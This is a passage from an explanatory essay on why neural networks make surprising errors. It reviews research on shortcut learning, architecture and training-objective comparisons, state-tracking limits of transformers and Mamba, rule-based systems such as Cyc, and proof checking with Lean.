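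The paper's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, worked much better. For each known shortcut, it makes altered copies of the training pictures, such as copies with swapped backgrounds, and trains a separate last layer on each kind of copy. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture shows and weights the layers accordingly. Accuracy on the car pictures was 96.7% for the usual mix and about 91% when both cues were misleading. Developers can therefore avoid a Whac-A-Mole effect when they know all the shortcuts.

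It is difficult to know every shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of repair methods, points out that the usual tests show whether a model avoids a known shortcut, but not whether it has switched to a sensible rule. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a stronger result, that no method can, in general, identify shortcuts without extra information. Two different accounts of how the data arose can fit the same training distribution but imply that different features will remain reliable, as with the pictures of stars and moons.

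### Networks may already have learned the right features

Some repairs need very little data, because a network that relies on a shortcut may also have learned the features it needs to work without that shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network handled worst.

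In one version, the background matched the bird in every training picture. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but it rose to 94% when the researchers replaced the test pictures' backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. The first network could recognise the birds almost as well, but a misleading background outweighed what it had learned about them.

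These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which could have taught them about birds. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and got every picture in their worst group wrong. When the bottom half showed another digit or a garment, a simple classifier could still identify it from the networks' internal values. For cars and trucks, the classifier was reliable only if the digit didn't match the label in some of the training pictures, though as few as 1% was enough.

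The repair follows from this result. The last layer of a network combines the features that earlier layers have detected and turns them into an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues discarded that layer and trained a new one on a small set in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label:

| Task | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
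| Blond hair or not | The person's sex | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences are logically related | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of groups such as Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points, as we would expect when a network stops using a cue that is usually right. The gains were smaller on the two language tasks.

This qualifies the idea that networks stop learning once they have found a simple rule. In Tsiokos's invented game, quantities that the prediction did not require became harder to read from the network during training. In the photographs, the useful features survived, perhaps because even a few exceptions to the simple rule, or earlier training on other pictures, helped preserve them. Some surprising errors may therefore come from how a network weights the features it has learned, which can be corrected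 with little compute by retraining one layer.

The method still requires someone to know the shortcut, because they must recognise and collect pictures that break the misleading connection for its balanced set. Li and colleagues tested the method on their pictures of cars. With labels for the background alone, it made the network slightly more dependent on the extra object. With labels for both the background and the object, accuracy on the hardest pictures rose only from 28.4% to 44.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a later version that avoids the need for balanced data by giving more weight to held-out examples with large errors. Some of those examples must still break the misleading connection, since those are the ones that need more weight.

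### Examples that reward a general rule

Developers can also design the training so that no shortcut works for long. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack systematic compositionality, the ability to understand new combinations of known parts. Someone who learns a new verb can immediately use it with "twice" or "backwards". *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reports that a network can acquire this ability if its training consists of practice in combining known parts.

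In meta-learning for compositionality, each training episode is a small language lesson with made-up words. The network receives a few instructions with their correct outputs, then a new instruction to carry out. Suppose one lesson shows that "blick" means a red circle, and that adding "tam" after a word means showing its symbol three times. The correct output for "blick tam" is then three red circles. The same words may mean something else in the next lesson, so memorising their meanings doesn't help. To do well across lessons, the network has to infer the meanings from each lesson's examples and combine them.

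The network was a standard transformer, so its new ability came from the training. Lake and Baroni also tested people on instructions of this kind and found that the network generalised in a similar way. These results are strong evidence against the claim that neural networks cannot recombine parts systematically.

The training taught the network a general skill, but only within the range of lessons the researchers had designed. The network could use a new word in familiar kinds of instruction, but it failed when the correct output was longer than those it had practised or when a sentence had a more complex structure. A person who understands "twice" doesn't need separate practice with longer sentences.

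*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar result with combinations of colours and animals. After training on many related tasks, a network could infer the rules of a new task from examples and apply them to combinations missing from those examples. Like people in an earlier experiment, it also learned better when related examples were grouped than when they were mixed. The order of the examples can therefore matter as well as their content.

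### Training a network to see as infants do

Newborn babies see blurred shapes, with little contrast or colour, and their sight sharpens over years. A network normally gets sharp, full-colour pictures from the start. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) used decades of research on infants and children to design a training schedule that follows the development of sharpness, contrast and colour vision. The resulting models relied on shape more than any reported before. They were also better at recognising abstract shapes and more resistant to distorted pictures and adversarial inputs.

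A plausible reason is that blur hides fine textures. The network would then have to use outlines early in training, and it might keep using them once textures became visible. Blurring the early pictures would change which rule is easiest to find without requiring more pictures.

But relying on shape does not guarantee robustness. Kirichenko and colleagues compared a standard network with one trained on pictures whose textures had been replaced. When shape and texture conflicted, the standard network followed shape 21.4% of the time and the second network 81.4%. The second network was nevertheless slightly less accurate on distorted photographs, at 38.1% against 39.8%. A network trained on texture-replaced pictures also remained vulnerable to the carton watermark. The infant schedule's reported gains on distortions and adversarial inputs are therefore better evidence for it than its record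 shape score.

### Synthetic examples and learning from rewards

Developers can use synthetic data to add examples of cases that are rare in the world, but a concept's frequency in the training data still matters. Udandarao and colleagues tested models trained on 30 million artificial pictures with artificial captions, and accuracy still depended on the logarithm of a concept's frequency. A developer can choose those frequencies when generating the data, but has to know what to generate. The swapped backgrounds in Last Layer Ensemble and the language lessons in Lake and Baroni's study worked because the researchers had already decided which cue was misleading or which skill the network should practise.

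Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results instead of giving it a correct output to copy. A language model that practises on problems with checkable answers can learn from its own attempts and find methods that appear in none of its examples. The evidence from reasoning models is mixed. They did better than earlier models on the puzzles about Alice's family, but their scores on competition problems were a poor guide to how they would do on a new version.

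KataGo's trouble with rings suggests that even unlimited practice can leave gaps, because a reward corrects a mistake only if practice leads to a position where the mistake matters. The rapid rise in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that newer language models are better at tasks they have not seen, although outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, synthetic games or other changes. A clearer test would be to remove every practice problem of one type, retrain the model, and measure how much of its ability on that type remained, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with sketches in 2024.

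## Would a different network design or training objective change the errors?

Researchers can also keep the training data the same and change the network. If the new network makes different mistakes, the data alone can't explain the old ones.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, made the most direct comparison of this kind for language models. They measured each model's loss, which is its average prediction error, on ordinary text and on the correct answers to test questions. Plotting one loss against the other as a model trains gives a loss-to-loss curve, which usually follows this formula:

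test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses a model could reach on the text and on the questions, given unlimited size and unlimited training data of the same kind. K and κ set the shape of the curve. Training a model for longer moves it down its curve. A change that affects how well skill at predicting text carries over to the questions puts the model on a different curve, much as training on a wider range of pictures put CLIP above the line for ImageNet models.

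The researchers compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from models that differed in training text, architecture, size and several other settings. The main architecture comparison was between Meta's transformer Llama and the state-space model Mamba. A transformer can look back at every earlier word, while Mamba reads the words in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size.

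Changing the training text moved the curve about 11 times as far as changing the architecture did (the areas between the old and new curves were 0.22 and 0.02). The table gives losses for models of about 420 million parameters after they had read about 8 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Lower is better:

| Training text | Model | Ordinary text | Average of five tests | ARC-Easy test |
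|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 5.73 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 5.27 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 5.96 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 6.07 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 6.25 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 6.34 |

The models trained on The Pile predicted ordinary text better than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, but they did much worse on the tests. Replacing Llama with Mamba made little difference to the averages.

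Some differences on individual tests were larger than the averages. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Mamba's loss was 0.46 lower than Llama's when both had trained on FineWeb-Edu. That is twice the gap between Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu and Llama trained on The Pile. The experiment shows that architecture had little effect on how well these models generalised overall, but it is much weaker evidence about individual surprising errors, because even the loss on a single test is an average.

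The models that the researchers trained themselves were also small, with at most about 420 million parameters, although they added published models of up to 20 billion. One Mamba model never did better than chance on a harder set of science questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that other architectures are unlikely to change the result, because Llama, GPT and Mamba represent the main designs in use. But they also suggest that these designs may share much the same inductive bias, in which case a design with a different bias could behave differently. Architecture still matters for accuracy, since a design that learns faster gets further down the same curve with the same amount of computing.

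### Was it the design or the training procedure?

New designs often come with new training procedures, so a good score doesn't show which was responsible. In June 2025 Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million parameters. It reportedly solved 41% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

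The brain inspired HRM's design. A slow module plans, a fast module works on the details, and an outer loop feeds the draft answer back into the model to be refined. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) tested these parts separately. HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so its ability on that set was real, but it scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the analysts replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, the score came within about five points of HRM's. The transformer was untuned and used less computation than HRM.

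The outer loop mattered much more. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes through the loop gave twice the score of one. Most of this benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but run with only one at test time beat a model trained with a single pass by more than 15 points.

HRM also learned mainly from the puzzles on which it would be tested. It trained on their example pairs, though not on the answers it had to give. When ARC Prize trained it on these examples alone, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when they were included. At test time HRM receives only the grid to transform and a code number for the puzzle, without the examples, so it must have learned during training which rule belongs to that number. It therefore can't attempt a new puzzle without further training, whereas a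 person who had solved as many puzzles could at least try the next one.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified HRM's design and got a better score. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It keeps HRM's two internal states but updates both with the same small network (*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, 2026). These scores are well below those of the best current systems, but they make it hard to credit HRM's success to its two specialised modules.

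The simpler model also depends on code numbers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that replacing the code number with a blank or random one reduced the model's accuracy to zero. Taking a vote among 1,000 attempts at altered versions of a puzzle added 10.75 points, and the model reached most of its final accuracy at the first step of recursion. ARC Prize nevertheless called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". None of these comparisons measured whether the designs failed on the same puzzles.

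### Keeping track of a light switch

Architecture makes a much clearer difference on tasks where a system has to keep track of something that changes. Suppose a light is off, and you read a row of digits in which 1 means "flip the switch" and 0 means "do nothing". After 1, 0, 1, 1, the light has gone on, stayed on, gone off and come on again. Computer scientists call the task of working out whether the light ends up on "parity", because the answer depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

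A recurrent network can solve parity by storing whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even and switching that value at every 1. It applies the same rule at every digit, however long the sequence. A transformer processes all the digits at once through a fixed number of layers, so it needs a different method.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained networks on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. They also gave some recurrent networks extra memory. A stack is a pile of items from which the network can take only the top one, while a tape is a row of cells that it can move along, reading and writing. The table gives the share of output symbols that each network got right, taking the best of at least ten training runs:

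| Task | Recurrent | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.0% |
| Reverse a string | 62.0% | 100% | 100% | 62.3% |
| Write a string twice | 50.3% | 52.8% | 100% | 52.8% |
| Add two binary numbers | 50.3% | 52.7% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Multiply two binary numbers | 50.0% | 52.7% | 58.5% | 52.2% |
| Sort symbols | 27.9% | 78.1% | 70.7% | 91.9% |

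Guessing would give 20% on sorting and 50% on the other tasks. On parity, the best transformer did little better than guessing. It did well at sorting, where the answer depends only on how many of each symbol there are, not on their order.

The results mostly follow the theory of computation, which classifies tasks by the kind of memory they need. Reversing a string requires a stack, because the last symbol in has to be the first one out. Writing a string twice requires something like a tape. The researchers generated new examples throughout training, but more examples of the same lengths did not help the networks that lacked the right memory.

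Delétang and colleagues suspect that the transformer failed because of how it represents position. A transformer needs a code for each symbol's position, and inputs longer than those in training bring codes that were absent from training. Its internal values on inputs of length 50 resembled those at length 40, but at length 150 they were completely different. The researchers tried five ways of handling position, and none solved parity. Their training didn't find weights that worked, but they can't rule out that such weights exist.

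### Why Mamba shares the transformer's limit

For some harder tasks, the limit lies in what the architecture can compute, however well it is trained. Put five balls, A to E, in places 1 to 5, then make these swaps:

| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Places 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

Ball E ends in place 3. If you make the first two swaps in the opposite order, it ends in place 1. Because the order matters, you can't work out where the ball ends just by counting the swaps of each kind, the way you could count the 1s for the light switch.

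*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved a limit on such tasks for Mamba and an earlier state-space model called S4. With a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, these models can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which can be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps however long the input is. Earlier work had shown the same for transformers. Tracking five balls through any number of swaps is almost certainly not in TC⁰, so each of these models should start to fail at some input length.

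The result is surprising because Mamba reads its input in order, like a recurrent network. Its summary is a list of numbers, and it updates each of them separately:

new value = a × old value + b

Here a and b depend on the current word. A recurrent network would also apply a nonlinear function to the result and could mix the numbers at each step. Mamba only rescales each number and adds to it, so a single update can't move a value from one slot to another, which a swap requires. This gives some idea of why reading in order is not enough, though it isn't the proof.

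Merrill and colleagues also trained the models on rearrangements of five objects. A one-layer recurrent network handled sequences of every length they tried, whereas transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. These three needed more layers even on an easier task that the theory doesn't rule out, so part of the difficulty may be learning the solution. S4 and Mamba often needed fewer layers than the transformer.

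The theoretical limit assumes that TC⁰ differs from a larger class called NC¹, as *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) points out. Nobody has proved that they differ, but most specialists believe they do, and the experiments are consistent with that.

Neither Llama's design nor Mamba's can track such changes over long inputs, so similar results from the two don't show that every architecture would give the same results.

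### What recurrence, written steps and memory change

Ordinary recurrence removes the limit, but it makes training slow because each step needs the result of the one before. Transformers can process a whole passage at once, which is a large part of their appeal. Merrill and colleagues found a compromise, a model in which the current input can change how all the numbers in the summary mix. It learned the rearrangements with one layer, and computers can still do much of its work in parallel. The researchers left open whether it would be practical for large language models.

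Smaller changes are enough for simpler tasks. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) describes earlier proofs that Mamba can't solve parity for inputs of every length, because the factor *a* in its updates is never negative. If *a* can be −1, the task becomes easy. The model can then start at +1 and multiply by −1 whenever it reads a 1, so the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 gives −1, −1, +1, −1, where −1 means that the light is on. But this change doesn't extend to more complex tasks, and one design that handles more of them can't remember the last value it received until a new one arrives, which Mamba can do.

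A language model can also get round the limit by writing down intermediate steps. The proofs concern a single pass through the layers. A model that writes out the arrangement after every swap makes a new pass for each word it writes, so the number of passes grows with the input, and each step requires only one swap. DeepSeek-R1 did something similar when it spelled out DEEPSEEK before counting the Ds. But every step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, it will get through 500 swaps without a mistake only about 61% of the time.

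A network with a suitable architecture won't necessarily learn to use it. Tsiokos's networks were recurrent, but they still lost track of the hidden switch after some long runs of neutral boards. Such runs were rare, so the resulting errors had little effect on training. Delétang and colleagues, by contrast, trained their networks on tasks where a wrong memory often produced a wrong answer.

State tracking can explain only some surprising errors. Following chess moves or the values of variables in a computer program can be as hard as following the five balls, depending on the notation. People would also lose track of 500 swaps without pencil and paper, so a failure there might not surprise anyone. The car-wash question involves one short trip, so a limit on long inputs can't explain the answer "walk". The ring weakness in Go also remained when researchers replaced the convolutional network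 with a vision transformer.

### Recognising pictures by redrawing them

For some purposes, the training objective may matter more than the architecture. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared networks trained on ImageNet with people's judgements of which objects are similar. Larger networks were more accurate but did not consistently match people better. How well a network matched people depended mainly on its objective and training settings, and less on its architecture or size.

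An ordinary classifier may label a cow from the grass alone, but a model that learns to generate pictures of cows has to learn what a cow looks like. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tests whether this makes the model's errors more like people's.

They used three programs that generate pictures from text: Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti. To classify a picture with Imagen or Stable Diffusion, they added random noise to it and asked the program to restore it as "a bad photo of a dog", then as a bad photo of a cat, and so on through the possible labels. The label whose restored picture was closest to the original became the answer. Parti works differently and can directly calculate how probable the picture is under each label. If all the labels are equally likely beforehand, the label that makes the picture most probable is also the most probable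 label:

P(label | picture) ∝ P(picture | label)

The researchers used the 17 sets of altered pictures from the 2021 study of human and machine vision. Shape bias is measured on the pictures with swapped surfaces. It is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all those that match either the shape or the surface. People's shape bias averages 96%.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
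|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 wordings of each label | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, one wording | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B, an ordinary classifier | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

Imagen's errors were the most human-like that anyone had recorded, although people still agreed with one another considerably more than Imagen agreed with them. But Imagen and CLIP were equally accurate with 80 wordings, and their kappas differed by only 0.03. Part of Imagen's advantage over ViT-22B may also arise because kappa's maximum is lower when two systems differ in accuracy.

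Besides their objectives, the models differed in their training pictures, size, language components and picture resolution. Some of the training collections probably contained many drawings and paintings, and CLIP's ability to recognise such pictures depended heavily on having seen others like them in training. Imagen worked with pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture before classification begins. This could have encouraged it to use shape whatever its objective.

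Jaini and colleagues tested the effect of noise separately by adding the kind used to train Imagen to an ordinary ResNet-50's pictures, both in training and at test time. The network's shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, so the noise may explain much of the shape bias in the picture generators. But its accuracy on the altered pictures fell from 56% to 43%, and its kappa with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18. Using shape, as people do, is therefore not enough to make a network's errors humanlike. With the noise in training only, shape bias rose to 57% and kappa to 0.24, while accuracy hardly changed.

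CLIP's two rows show that shape bias also depends on how researchers use a trained model. Using 80 prompt wordings instead of one reduced shape bias by 23 points and raised accuracy by 16, with no change to the network.

All three image generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they also had trouble drawing objects upside down. Imagen did badly on pictures that retained only fine detail. The method is also too slow for everyday use because it has to test every possible label.

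Jaini and colleagues' results are good evidence that networks can make more human-like errors than standard classifiers do, but only suggestive evidence that learning to generate pictures is the reason. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would have to train the same architecture on the same pictures, once to label them and once to generate them. In the experiments on self-supervised networks and on CLIP, changing the objective in other ways had little effect on the errors.

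### Training on human judgements of similarity

The training objective can also reward a network for judging similarity as people do. In a common psychology test, people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Given a lizard, a dog and a leaf, most people would probably choose the leaf, but a network that relies on colour and texture might choose the dog.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used this test to retrain vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in Nature in 2025). Human judgements are expensive to collect, so they first adjusted a large model, the teacher, to predict the choices in an existing collection. It matched 61.7% of them. The best possible score was about 66.7%, because people disagree with one another. The researchers then used the teacher to judge many triplets from ImageNet, and trained other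 models to reproduce its judgements.

The models had differed from people most on broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants. In a new test of these distinctions, the original models chose the same picture as most people 36% to 57% of the time (guessing would give 33%). After retraining, they did so 66% to 69% of the time. That is more often than people agreed with one another (62%), because the models were compared with the majority choice. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their colours, textures and backgrounds, and retraining moved lizards closer to other animals.

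Retraining also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. For the broad distinctions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from between about −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. This could make errors less surprising even without reducing their number, because a model would be more likely to signal doubt on cases that people also find hard. But the test measured uncertainty about similarity, and a model could still be confident when it gives a picture the wrong label.

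Retraining made the models more accurate too. In 32 of 40 comparisons, they did better at learning a new category from a single example. They were also more accurate when the kinds of object within a category changed between training and testing. On ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people find easier, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points, and one model's accuracy rose to 1.6 times its previous level. If both figures describe the same model, its accuracy rose from about 16% to about 25%, so it still misclassified about three-quarters of the pictures.

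This is stronger evidence for changing the objective than the comparison of picture generators, because Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the same models before and after retraining. But the retraining also added information from people, so we can't credit the gains to the form of the objective alone. Better similarity judgements also don't establish that the models' remaining mistakes are on the same pictures as people's.

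### Are more human-like errors also fewer?

Imagen got 29 of every 100 altered pictures wrong and ViT-22B got 20 wrong, but Imagen's errors were more like people's. In the everyday reasoning test, Gemma made more mistakes than DeepSeek-R1 but matched people's answers better. Retraining on human judgements made models more accurate and, in one respect, more human-like. A developer can therefore sometimes improve both accuracy and similarity to people, but can't assume that improving one will improve the other.

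Human-like errors are easier to anticipate, but a human reviewer may find them harder to catch. Suppose one system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. Fifteen would look absurd to a person, and five are the kind people also make. A reviewer who notices only the absurd errors misses the other five. A second system makes ten errors in the same cases, all the kind people also make, and the same reviewer misses all ten. The second system is more accurate and less surprising, but twice as many of its errors get past the reviewer.

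The best change depends on the error. When a model fails only on long sequences of changes, a developer has good reason to try recurrence, extra memory or written steps, since more examples of the same length may not help. When a vision model groups objects by colour or background, retraining it on human judgements is a better choice than using a larger network. No comparison here shows that a new architecture would fix errors like the one on the car wash question, and the results for Llama and Mamba suggest starting with the training data.

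## Would explicit rules, proof checkers or world models do better?

Every network compared so far learned its behaviour from examples. For decades, the main alternative was to write knowledge down as rules, and some researchers now want to return to rules or combine them with networks. Others want to keep neural networks but train them to predict how the world changes instead of which word comes next.

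### Rules at the edge of their knowledge

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, had several hundred rules for identifying bacterial infections and choosing antibiotics. In a blinded 1979 evaluation, specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis. They found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best-rated Stanford faculty member.

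According to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, MYCIN would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before the course ended. A doctor who matched MYCIN on meningitis would also know to treat the diarrhoea, so this error is surprising by the same standard as the car-wash answer.

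McCarthy called such systems "brittle". *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) quotes his explanation that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations. Doug Lenat, who had written two celebrated rule-based programs, said in an interview with WIRED (*CYC-O*) that by about 1983 almost every branch of AI was hitting "the same brick wall", which he blamed on a lack of common sense.

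### What Cyc tried to supply

Lenat's remedy was to write common sense down. He and his colleagues argued that people fall back on more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge runs out. Cyc, which he started in 1984, was therefore meant to hold both the facts in an encyclopedia and what its readers are assumed to know already, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

Cyc was also meant to use analogies, as a doctor who is stuck might think of a disease as an enemy and try to contain it. If Cyc had matched bacteria with soldiers and drugs with weapons, and had a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an army, it could suggest a medical version of that rule. Lenat and colleagues expected new knowledge to become easier to add as Cyc grew, since most new entries would resemble old ones.

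Lenat (1995) reported that the Cyc project had taken about 100 person-years and produced roughly a million handwritten statements. He hoped this would be enough for Cyc to start learning from text in the mid-1990s, although he wrote that he had begun "knowing we had little chance of success".

The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt questioned Cyc in 1994. He told Stanford Magazine that its knowledge included the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that people die without food. This was one short session with an early version, but the gap is as odd as the errors chatbots make. Cyc was later used commercially. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016), the Cleveland Clinic worked with a company called Lucid to use Cyc to find patients for clinical studies, which required adding new medical information to it.

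Assessments of Cyc as a whole differ. Liu, in *Cyc*, counts 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make AI based on explicit symbols work. Outsiders have had little chance to judge for themselves, because most of Cyc is proprietary and the free version contained only a small part of it. The record is good evidence that writing down common sense is slow and that Cyc did not start learning rapidly on its own, as expected. It doesn't show how often Cyc would make a surprising error today.

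### A missing rule and a learned shortcut

Suppose a rule-based assistant contains the rule "if the destination is less than 500 metres away, recommend walking". Asked about the car wash, it would give the same wrong answer as the chatbots, for a different reason:

| | Hand-written rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Why it says "walk" | Nobody wrote the exception | Training gave too much weight to distance |
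| What the developer can see | The rule that produced the answer | Millions or billions of numbers, which researchers can interpret only in part |
| The repair | Add the exception and look for conflicts with other rules | Change the data or the training and test again |
| What the repair covers | Whatever the new rule covers | Uncertain until somebody tests it |

The rule-based error is much easier to diagnose. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, emphasise that a system like Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and where each piece of knowledge came from. But this helps mainly after something has gone wrong, because a developer reading through a million rules will not easily notice that one is missing.

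A well-chosen rule can correct many errors at once. The rule "To have work done on an object, bring the object" would also give the right answer about fitting new tyres. But it would be wrong for a mobile car wash or a house painter, so somebody would have to write those exceptions too. The developers of expert systems and the engineers who taught Waymo's cars about poles, then gates and chains, have had a similar problem. They can correct the cases they think of, but others keep occurring.

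### A public store of knowledge

In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) propose trying again with an open project, an idea that came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers. The project would create a public collection of knowledge modules that people can inspect and verify. Each module would record where its contents came from and the contexts in which they apply, and an engineer could install it as easily as a software library. Language models would help draft the entries, and people would check them.

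They argue that much of a language model's knowledge is only implicit, so nobody can guarantee when the model will use it. Explicit knowledge should do better where the rules are already known and accuracy matters, as in calculating income tax. They also say that people easily beat chatbots at arithmetic because people learn rules for adding and multiplying instead of relying on large numbers of examples.

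The networks studied by Nanda and colleagues, and some of those tested by Delétang and colleagues, learned general methods of addition from examples. So the arithmetic example doesn't support the stronger conclusion some people draw, that a system which learns from data must keep making such errors. Chaudhri and colleagues are right on the narrower point that learning from data doesn't guarantee a general rule.

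It is also unclear how much a store of facts would help with the car wash, since the models that Wu and colleagues tested often had the relevant common sense but did not use it. An outside store would help only if the system looked up the fact at the right moment. A system that applied the fact too readily would make the opposite mistake, which was more common in Li and colleagues' tests.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose a competing explanation, that jagged intelligence comes from a missing training signal for abilities that are hard to infer from behaviour alone. These abilities include monitoring one's own thinking, switching flexibly between approaches and remembering particular events. If they are right, a system could have access to every fact it needs and still not notice when a question calls for one. To test this directly, researchers could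 give one copy of a model the missing facts, train another copy in when to use the facts it already has, and compare the errors that remain.

The best-supported part of the proposal is its focus on verification, but even there someone has to match ordinary language to the formal entries. Chaudhri and colleagues point out that "contains" means different things in "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol", and that current formal theories offer no good way to tell which is meant.

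### A language model with a proof checker

Mathematics is the field where explicit rules and neural networks already work well together. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. At its core is a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved. A language model can work with it as follows:

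1. A person or a model translates the problem into Lean.
2. The model proposes a step or a complete proof.
3. Lean either rejects the attempt and gives an error message, or shows what remains to be proved.
4. The model tries again until the kernel accepts a complete proof or time runs out.

Proof checking excludes many errors that language models make in written mathematics, such as skipping a case, miscalculating or applying a theorem where its conditions don't hold. Even if the model proposes 999 bad proofs, the one that the kernel accepts will be valid. A user has to trust the kernel and check that the proof adds no unapproved axioms, but doesn't have to trust the network. When the network can't solve a problem, the kernel accepts no proof, so the failure is obvious.

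Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned in this way. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described it in Nature in 2025. A language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof practised proving or disproving them, with Lean checking the results. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry program, it earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for the whole competition.

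Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced formally verified solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 competition. Gemini Deep Think also solved five, writing its proofs in ordinary language for human graders. The checker's clearest advantage there is certainty that the proofs are correct.

### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what the user meant. Take the problem about Oliver's kiwis, where the right total is 190. A model that wrongly subtracts the five small kiwis could ask Lean to verify this:

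44 + 58 + (2 × 44 − 5) = 185

Lean will accept the equation because it is true. The user would then have a machine-checked proof and the wrong number of kiwis.

Lean's conventions can also mislead a translator. Lean defines subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) to stop at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement "a − b is never negative" is then easy to prove, although it is false for ordinary subtraction. Contradictory assumptions are worse. If a translator accidentally requires a number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3, every conclusion about that number has a valid proof.

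For the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the problems for AlphaProof by hand, which avoided most of the risk of mistranslation. Faulty translations did little harm in training, because a program can practise on any precise statement, even one that doesn't match the original problem. They matter much more to someone who wants the answer to the original problem.

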